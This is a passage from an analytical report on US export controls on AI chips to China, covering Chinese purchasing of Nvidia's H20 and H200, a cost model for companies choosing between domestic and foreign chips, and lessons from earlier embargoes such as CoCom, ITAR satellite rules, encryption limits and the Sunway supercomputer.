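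Fear of a ban is harder to detect because it can raise purchases as well as reduce them. A company that fears a ban on new sales may buy as many chips as it can while they are available, because the ban would not remove chips it has already installed. Its fear would show in longer-term decisions, such as which chips its engineers write software for.

For the H200, the evidence points mainly to state direction. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, an eight-chip server was being offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. This is one person's account of asking prices, not a record of sales. But with so many chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the increase is difficult to explain unless permission to import them was hard to get.

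There are other signs that companies still wanted American chips:

- ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with US export rules. The list price of the order was over $35 billion.
- Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the American rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.
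- Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong roughly doubled in a year, to $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, although licensed H200s made up less than $0.9 billion of it. Some of these customers build servers for others, so the chips may not all have gone to Chinese users.

Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia do not need Beijing's permission to import them, but they risk Washington cutting them off. Cutting-edge companies still chose Nvidia chips there, which suggests that neither fear of a ban nor satisfaction with Chinese chips was enough to stop them.

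Domestic competition is a better explanation in the H20's case. According to Epoch AI, the average Ascend chip that Huawei makes in 2026 does about four times as much arithmetic as an H20, though the H20 has fast memory and runs Nvidia's software. But Chinese chips cannot have improved enough between April and October 2025 to explain why H20 sales fell from billions of dollars to $50 million. Some of the earlier orders were probably stockpiling, since buyers could see that the H20 might be banned next. The larger changes in those months were the American ban and Beijing's response to it.

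Beijing's reported conditions for the H200 favoured Chinese chips for running models but allowed American ones for training, where Chinese chips have more trouble. This also suggests that officials considered domestic chips good enough for some purposes but not others. Huawei's supply shortage makes demand for the H200 harder to interpret, because a company may want one simply because it cannot get an Ascend.

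Fear of a ban may matter more to officials than to companies. A company that buys an H200 gets the full benefit of a better chip but bears only a small part of the national risk of depending on Washington. It also ignores the orders that Huawei loses. Officials have reason to consider both, so they may block purchases of chips that almost every company wants. If so, state direction and fear of a ban are overlapping explanations, because the fear is part of why officials intervene.

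Two policy changes would make it clearer why companies keep buying Chinese chips. If Beijing lifted its import limits for a year, continued orders for Chinese chips would show how much companies preferred them or feared another ban. If Washington guaranteed supply for several years while Beijing kept its limits, a rise in long-term contracts or new CUDA projects would show that fear of a ban had been discouraging these commitments.

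### Why substitution can outlast the control

A supplier that invested during a control can keep selling after the control ends, even at prices too low to have justified the investment. Suppose a Chinese chip designer has to charge $20,000 a chip to recover all its costs, including $8,000 for design work, staff training and equipment it has already paid for. If Nvidia returns and drives the price down to $14,000, the designer won't recover its full investment, but it will keep selling because each additional chip costs only $12,000 to make.

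This protection is temporary because AI chips become outdated within a few years. A company that expects to sell the next generation at $14,000 a chip will not spend $8,000 a chip on developing it unless the state covers the loss. Fabs stay useful for longer because their machines can make several generations of chips, including those used in phones. Trained engineers can also move to another Chinese company.

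Relaxing a control also creates new opponents of imports. Chinese chip designers, their workers and the local governments that invested in them stand to lose if customers return to Nvidia. They have more reason to lobby than any single buyer, just as Nvidia lobbied for months in Washington to reopen the Chinese market. The proposal to tie H200 purchases to domestic chips would have protected them directly. Little of this lobbying in Beijing is public, so it is a plausible but undocumented cause of continued substitution.

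Uncertain supply matters even to buyers who do not care about national self-reliance. Suppose a company switched to domestic chips during a ban and can now buy foreign ones again. It plans to add chips steadily over three years, which would cost $100 million using domestic chips or $70 million using foreign ones. The company still has its old CUDA software, so switching back is free.

Now suppose that a new ban might arrive halfway through. The company would have spent $35 million on foreign chips and would need $50 million for domestic ones to finish its plan. It would also pay $90 million to adapt its software again, retrain staff and wait for a supplier that had given its place in the queue to someone else. The total is $175 million. If *p* is the probability of a ban, the expected cost of choosing foreign chips is:

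70 × (1 − *p*) + 175*p* = 70 + 105*p*

This equals the $100 million cost of domestic chips when *p* is about 29 per cent. Above that, the company should reject the cheaper foreign chip. A 29 per cent risk over three years is about 11 per cent a year, which is low given that Washington restricted Nvidia's best legal chip for China three times between October 2022 and April 2025. If the company thinks the chance of a ban is 50 per cent, the foreign chip would have to be 60 per cent cheaper to be worth buying.

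The company could also keep its software working on both platforms. If that costs $18 million over the three years and removes the $90 million switching cost, using foreign chips with a domestic fallback has an expected cost of 88 + 15*p*. This is the cheapest plan when the probability of a ban is between 20 and 80 per cent. Leading Chinese laboratories already do something similar when they train models on Nvidia chips and run them on domestic ones. Relaxing a control may therefore bring back many sales without restoring much dependence, because customers who return keep their alternative ready.

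Real prices are close to the example. At $27,000 for an H200 and Epoch AI's assumed $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, the H200 costs about 37 per cent less for the same amount of arithmetic. Yet companies ordered 2 million H200s despite the risk of another ban. One reason is that many still had most of their software on CUDA, so they did not face the choice in the example. They also could not count on getting enough domestic chips, as the company in the example could. Software lock-in would help substitution persist after a control is relaxed, but too few companies seem to have moved fully to Huawei for lock-in to explain what happened in 2025 and 2026.

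### Which chips should the United States sell?

Washington could sell older chips to keep China dependent, deny both chips and chipmaking tools, or sell the best chips and deny only the tools. These policies are based on different predictions.

| Policy | Chinese AI companies | Chinese chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Sell older chips | Buy them in volume and keep using CUDA | Loses orders and learns more slowly |
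| Deny chips and tools | Have much less computing power | Gains orders but lacks the machines to fill them |
| Sell the best chips, deny tools | Prefer American chips for most work | Loses orders and falls further behind in manufacturing |

The H200 policy tested the case for selling older chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, argued in January 2026 that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Chinese companies' orders were consistent with his prediction, but Beijing's response kept it from coming true. By admitting H200s mainly for training, Beijing could use American chips where its own were weakest and keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Even unlimited imports might have taken few orders from Huawei in 2026, because Huawei already had more than it could fill. The H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong have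 about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year, so Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its industry.

This gives some support to the case for denying China both chips and tools. If Beijing turns away most H200s anyway, an American ban on them causes little extra substitution. But the ban also denies China little computing power, perhaps only that of the 200,000 or fewer chips Beijing was willing to admit. The H20 supports the case less. Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars' worth each quarter until the ban, and sales did not recover when Washington reversed it. If the ban prompted Beijing's campaign against American chips, Nvidia lost a market because of four months of denial and has not regained it. The timing fits that account but does not prove it, since Beijing might have started the campaign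 later without a ban.

Nobody has tried Thompson's proposal to sell China the best chips but deny it chipmaking tools. Washington kept most of its tool controls but never granted Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies would almost certainly want Blackwell chips, since sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server. Beijing's reaction is harder to predict. It would lose more by refusing better chips, especially if tool controls kept Chinese output low, but those chips would also threaten Huawei more. When Thompson made the proposal in February 2025, Chinese companies were still buying American chips with little interference from Beijing, but by late 2026 the policy needed Beijing's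 cooperation as well as Washington's.

The RTX Pro 5500 orders may show how willing Beijing is to admit chips that Washington allows to be sold. The cards comply with American rules, and companies could use them to run models, which Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese chips. If Beijing admits most of the 3 million cards, either its resistance to American hardware is weaker or China's chip shortage is worse than the H200 episode suggests. If it blocks them, American permission to sell will do little to slow Chinese substitution.

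## What earlier technology embargoes left behind

The H20 and H200 episodes are too recent to show whether Chinese companies will still be avoiding American chips in ten years. Older embargoes have run long enough to show lasting effects, and the most useful cases involve Soviet computers, commercial satellites, encryption software and processors for Chinese supercomputers. Substitutes succeeded in some of these cases and failed in others, often for reasons that had little to do with the embargo.

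### Soviet computers under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, mainly NATO countries and Japan, met in Paris to agree on which goods to withhold. The ban on computers was partial. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to the East to keep Britain cooperating, while faster machines stayed under strict control.

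The Soviet Union responded by joining five East European countries in 1969 to develop Ryad, a family of computers copied from IBM's System/360. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) explains that they chose IBM's design because it was proven and because plenty of software and design information was available for it. IBM's technical documents helped the Ryad designers more than the IBM machines they managed to obtain.

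Building the machines was harder than copying the design. An East German Ryad ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on another Ryad model failed. Weak microelectronics and poor supply of parts held the project back, and users got little help with maintenance or software. The first Ryad computers entered production in 1972, seven or eight years after the IBM machines they were modeled on.

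The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It expected the lag to grow to about 15 years by the late 1980s, when the bloc's computers would match Western models of the early 1970s. In 1988 a National Research Council committee put the lag at five to ten years in many computer technologies, so the CIA's forecast may have been too pessimistic. Either way, the bloc was still well behind after two decades of copying. It was also tied to IBM's design, because new machines had to run existing programs. Its Ryad computers therefore never became a separate technology system in the way that Huawei's chips and software might.

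Researchers disagree about how much of this lag CoCom caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* mainly blames the Soviet economy. Trying out a new technology could make factory managers miss their quotas. Soviet engineers spent years reproducing a Western plant, and by then Western companies had moved on to newer technology. The bloc also obtained a great deal of forbidden technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands.

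Official estimates of the effect differ. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, thought that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from a department that wanted strict controls. The first suggested that the controls worked, and the second that they needed better enforcement.

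Later assessments are just as divided. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a review by Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, summarises historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technology. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that for practical purposes CoCom worked. Cappiello (2010), in a history thesis on the 1960s, argues that policies on both sides widened the gap. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The West kept its lead, but how much of that lead CoCom caused is unknown, because nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed if it had been free to buy from IBM.

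Cold War officials also judged the target's own research differently from today's critics. A National Academies report counted it as an advantage of denying technology that the Soviet Union had to spend heavily on military research and could not use Western results to avoid dead ends. Critics of the present controls see Chinese research as a drawback because it may produce a competitor. Both views are reasonable, since forced research wastes a rival's money if the products stay uncompetitive, as the Ryad computers did, but helps the rival if they become competitive.

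CoCom also hurt American suppliers. Seymour Goodman, who led the 1988 committee, said European executives had often told him that manufacturers chose Japanese components over American ones because the paperwork for reselling American parts was too burdensome (*U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*).

### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, allegedly helped Chinese engineers find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Congress responded by placing commercial satellites under the State Department's arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from 1999. Satellites with American parts could no longer fly on Chinese rockets, and buyers in other countries faced slower licensing.

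The French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. The component maker Com Dev said it had reduced its dependence on American parts because licensing delays were unacceptable (Via Satellite, *ITAR*, 2008). Satellite operators had a financial reason to want ITAR-free satellites, since Chinese launch bids were as much as 40 per cent below Western ones, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

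The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, while Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, The Space Review reports. These shares depend on very few sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the American share dropped by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45 per cent. American manufacturers won 13 orders that year and European ones 16, according to Flight International, so winning nine more of those 29 orders would have returned the American share to about 75 per cent.

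*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) makes the best case against blaming the rules. The American share had largely recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, a year before Washington relaxed the rules. Because the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, much of the revenue from 1996–98 came from satellites ordered earlier in the decade, when the same arms rules applied. The first revenue from an ITAR-free satellite came in April 2005, too late to explain most of the fall. Meanwhile, the dot-com collapse had bankrupted several American space companies.

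Hoffner adds that by 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned its ITAR-free satellites. A State Department investigation found that the most profitable model had contained controlled American parts all along.

These points are convincing about the ITAR-free satellites, but less so about slow licensing, which could have lost American companies ordinary orders from the start. Orders for 2000, which are not affected by the launch delay, fell at once, although European manufacturers were also becoming stronger competitors.

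Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. In a government survey published in 2007, companies reported losses of $2.35 billion over four years, or about $0.6 billion a year. According to Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward*, the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Both figures rely on the industry's own view of what it would have sold under looser rules.

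A second government survey, in 2014, found that about 26 per cent of companies had avoided exporting products covered by the arms rules, much as the Census study of the 2014 Russia controls found companies cutting back on unrestricted trade. Only 2 per cent of those surveyed in 2014 had moved production or research abroad.

In 2011 William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, called the market share "permanently lost" (*Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough For U.S. Satellite Industry*, Via Satellite, 2011). By Hoffner's figures, most of it had already returned. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) gives a lower figure for the recovery, about 50 per cent, and credits it to commercial space policy. The two figures may cover different years or kinds of satellite, but neither supports a permanent loss on the scale feared in 2011. China is an exception. The 2014 reform kept the ban on American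 satellite parts for China, so American manufacturers have been shut out of that market for more than 25 years.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

An encryption program is a set of written instructions, so anyone who copies them has the product. The United States still classed strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only programs with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a computer testing a million a second can try in under 13 days. Customers inside the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

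*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how US export controls on encryption failed. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source code, while American companies lobbied for permission to sell abroad. The US government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Foreign substitutes were only part of the reason, since the lobbying might eventually have succeeded without them. But once substitutes existed, the controls were hard to defend because they cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it.

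Encryption weakened to meet US export rules remained in software long after the rules were relaxed in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on short "export-grade" keys. Americans who used those websites were exposed along with everyone else.

Satellite navigation shows that countries may build substitutes even when nobody has cut them off. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and attribute these systems to the mere possibility of denial. Hoffner points to other motives for European and Chinese spending on space, including jobs and benefits for other industries. Even so, the existence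 of three alternatives to a free American system is strong evidence that governments will pay a great deal for security of supply.

### Intel processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites an April 2015 Wall Street Journal report that US agencies had blocked technology exports for a Chinese supercomputer. Intel had planned to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors. It reached 93 petaflops on the test used for the TOP500 ranking, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2, and stayed in first place for two years.

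The Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight must have been well under way by the time of Washington's refusal, so the refusal probably did not prompt China to build it. Only 14 months separated the two, and designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it take several years. A smaller Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011.

Tianhe-2 is better evidence of what the refusal changed. Its builders replaced their Intel accelerators with Chinese ones, and the upgraded machine reached 61 petaflops in 2018. The refusal probably caused both the substitution and a long delay in the upgrade. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, continued to obtain Intel's Xeon processors. Gregory Allen of CSIS called the ban "completely ineffective" against sales through shell companies.

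TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggested. On a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, it reached 0.37 petaflops at launch, less than the older Tianhe-2's 0.58. A decade later, China can still build very large supercomputers with its own processors. But Sunway has found few customers for its processors outside state-funded computing, because most commercial customers will not accept the high price and awkward software that a government will tolerate for one prestigious machine.

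### When does a substitute become competitive?

Four conditions help explain the different results. The table applies them to the older cases and to two Chinese industries today.

| | Market for the substitute | Other suppliers | Can the know-how be written down? | Speed of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Large, but closed and planned | Few, apart from theft and smuggling | Designs, but not chip production | Fast |
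| European satellites | Worldwide, a few dozen orders a year | Many, in Europe and elsewhere | Partly | Slow |
| Foreign encryption | Worldwide | Anyone who can program | Almost completely | Slow |
| Chinese supercomputers | A few state buyers | Intel, through shell companies | Designs, but not chip production | Fast |
| Chinese AI chips today | Very large and competitive | Nvidia, with limits | Designs and software, but not chip production | Very fast |
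| Chinese chipmaking tools today | Large in value, few units | Dutch and Japanese companies, with limits | Much less | Slower |

A replacement supplier needs a large enough market for its product. A handful of extra orders could double a satellite maker's share, but an AI chip maker needs hundreds of thousands of sales to spread its design costs. China's market is big enough for that. Market size did not help Soviet manufacturers much, because their customers could rarely choose another product and so put little pressure on them to improve. Huawei, by contrast, has to compete with several Chinese rivals as well as Nvidia.

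A company with access to other suppliers can replace one part at a time. European satellite makers only had to replace particular American components, while Soviet engineers had to reproduce a whole supply chain, often from stolen samples. China is between these extremes. Its fabs can still buy many foreign machines and parts, which makes it easier to introduce Chinese tools gradually, but they have no alternative foreign supplier of EUV machines.

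Know-how is easiest to transfer when the instructions are the product, as with encryption. Industrial instructions assume skills that the reader may not have. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Soviet managers made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve, adding the number of turns and the need to use both hands. China can hire engineers who have worked at ASML and other leading companies, an advantage the Soviet Union mostly lacked. These engineers bring skills that no manual contains, though each usually knows only a small part of a lithography machine.

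The speed of the frontier determines what a given delay costs. In Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, and their memory bandwidth roughly every 3.4 years. If the performance of a product doubles every *d* years, a rival that is *L* years behind faces a gap of:

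performance gap = 2^(*L*/*d*)

A late entrant whose chips lagged by seven years, as Soviet computers did in the mid-1970s, would be behind by a factor of about 30 in arithmetic but only about four in memory bandwidth. Its disadvantage would therefore be much smaller in running AI models, which depends more on bandwidth, than in training them.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recently proposed changes to US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. By the same formula, at the rate of progress in 16-bit arithmetic, that would cut the lag from roughly six and a half years to two and a half.

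Chipmaking tools are harder to copy than chips, but they stay useful for much longer, which gives China's toolmakers more time to copy them. The Chinese immersion scanner now on trial resembles an ASML model from 2008, and a reliable version would still be valuable to a fab, even though an AI chip with the performance of a 2008 processor would be worthless.

### Where the Soviet comparison breaks down

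The largest difference between the Soviet Union and China may be how well each economy has used the technology it obtained. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese companies are much better at this than Soviet ones were, because they compete with one another and sell abroad. It cites China's dominance in solar panels and batteries. The Hoover Institution partly disagrees, arguing that organisational problems similar to the Soviet Union's still hinder innovation and the wide use of imported technology in China.

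China's record in consumer and industrial products makes the Soviet comparison look weak in general. The comparison may fit better in industries where the state chooses the companies and guarantees their sales. Chinese chip executives complain that their tool industry is fragmented, which suggests it has some of the same problems, but it has paying customers and is still far from a planned industry.

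CoCom was also easier to run than today's controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives several reasons:

- Most members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China.
- Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 per cent of members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time.

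The Soviet bloc also made the embargo easier to enforce by isolating itself. Stalin kept it out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, and neither Moscow nor Beijing sought open trade with the West, as the Jamestown Foundation (2023) points out.

Even with these advantages, some restricted technology still got past CoCom's controls. During the 1970s its members requested thousands of exceptions a year. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

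Supporters of the present controls can reply that today's most important tools are much harder to copy or smuggle. A computer subpanel of the National Academies drew a similar distinction in *Finding Common Ground* (1991). It advised against controlling "commodities", which are small, cheap, widely sold and easy to replace with another product. One of its tests for a commodity was cumulative production of at least a million units. It thought controls could work for "high-walls" products. These are large, traceable and dependent on the maker for service, and a few suppliers make them in tens or hundreds.

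An ASML scanner fits the second description almost perfectly, because ASML makes few of them and each needs servicing for as long as it runs. An AI accelerator is closer to a commodity, because companies sell millions, a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase, and a buyer can run one without Nvidia's help. It differs from an ordinary commodity mainly because it is expensive and few companies can make it.

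The National Academies subpanel also noted that withholding manufacturing equipment limits a country's ability to build its own industry. The Soviet record supports that reasoning, since the bloc had IBM's designs but could not make good enough components. But even the small number of machines in the Toshiba sale gave the Soviet navy a lasting benefit. Hundreds of ASML's DUV machines are already in China, so the question now is whether the Netherlands will let ASML keep servicing them. The Dutch have more trade with China to lose than CoCom's members had with the Soviet Union.
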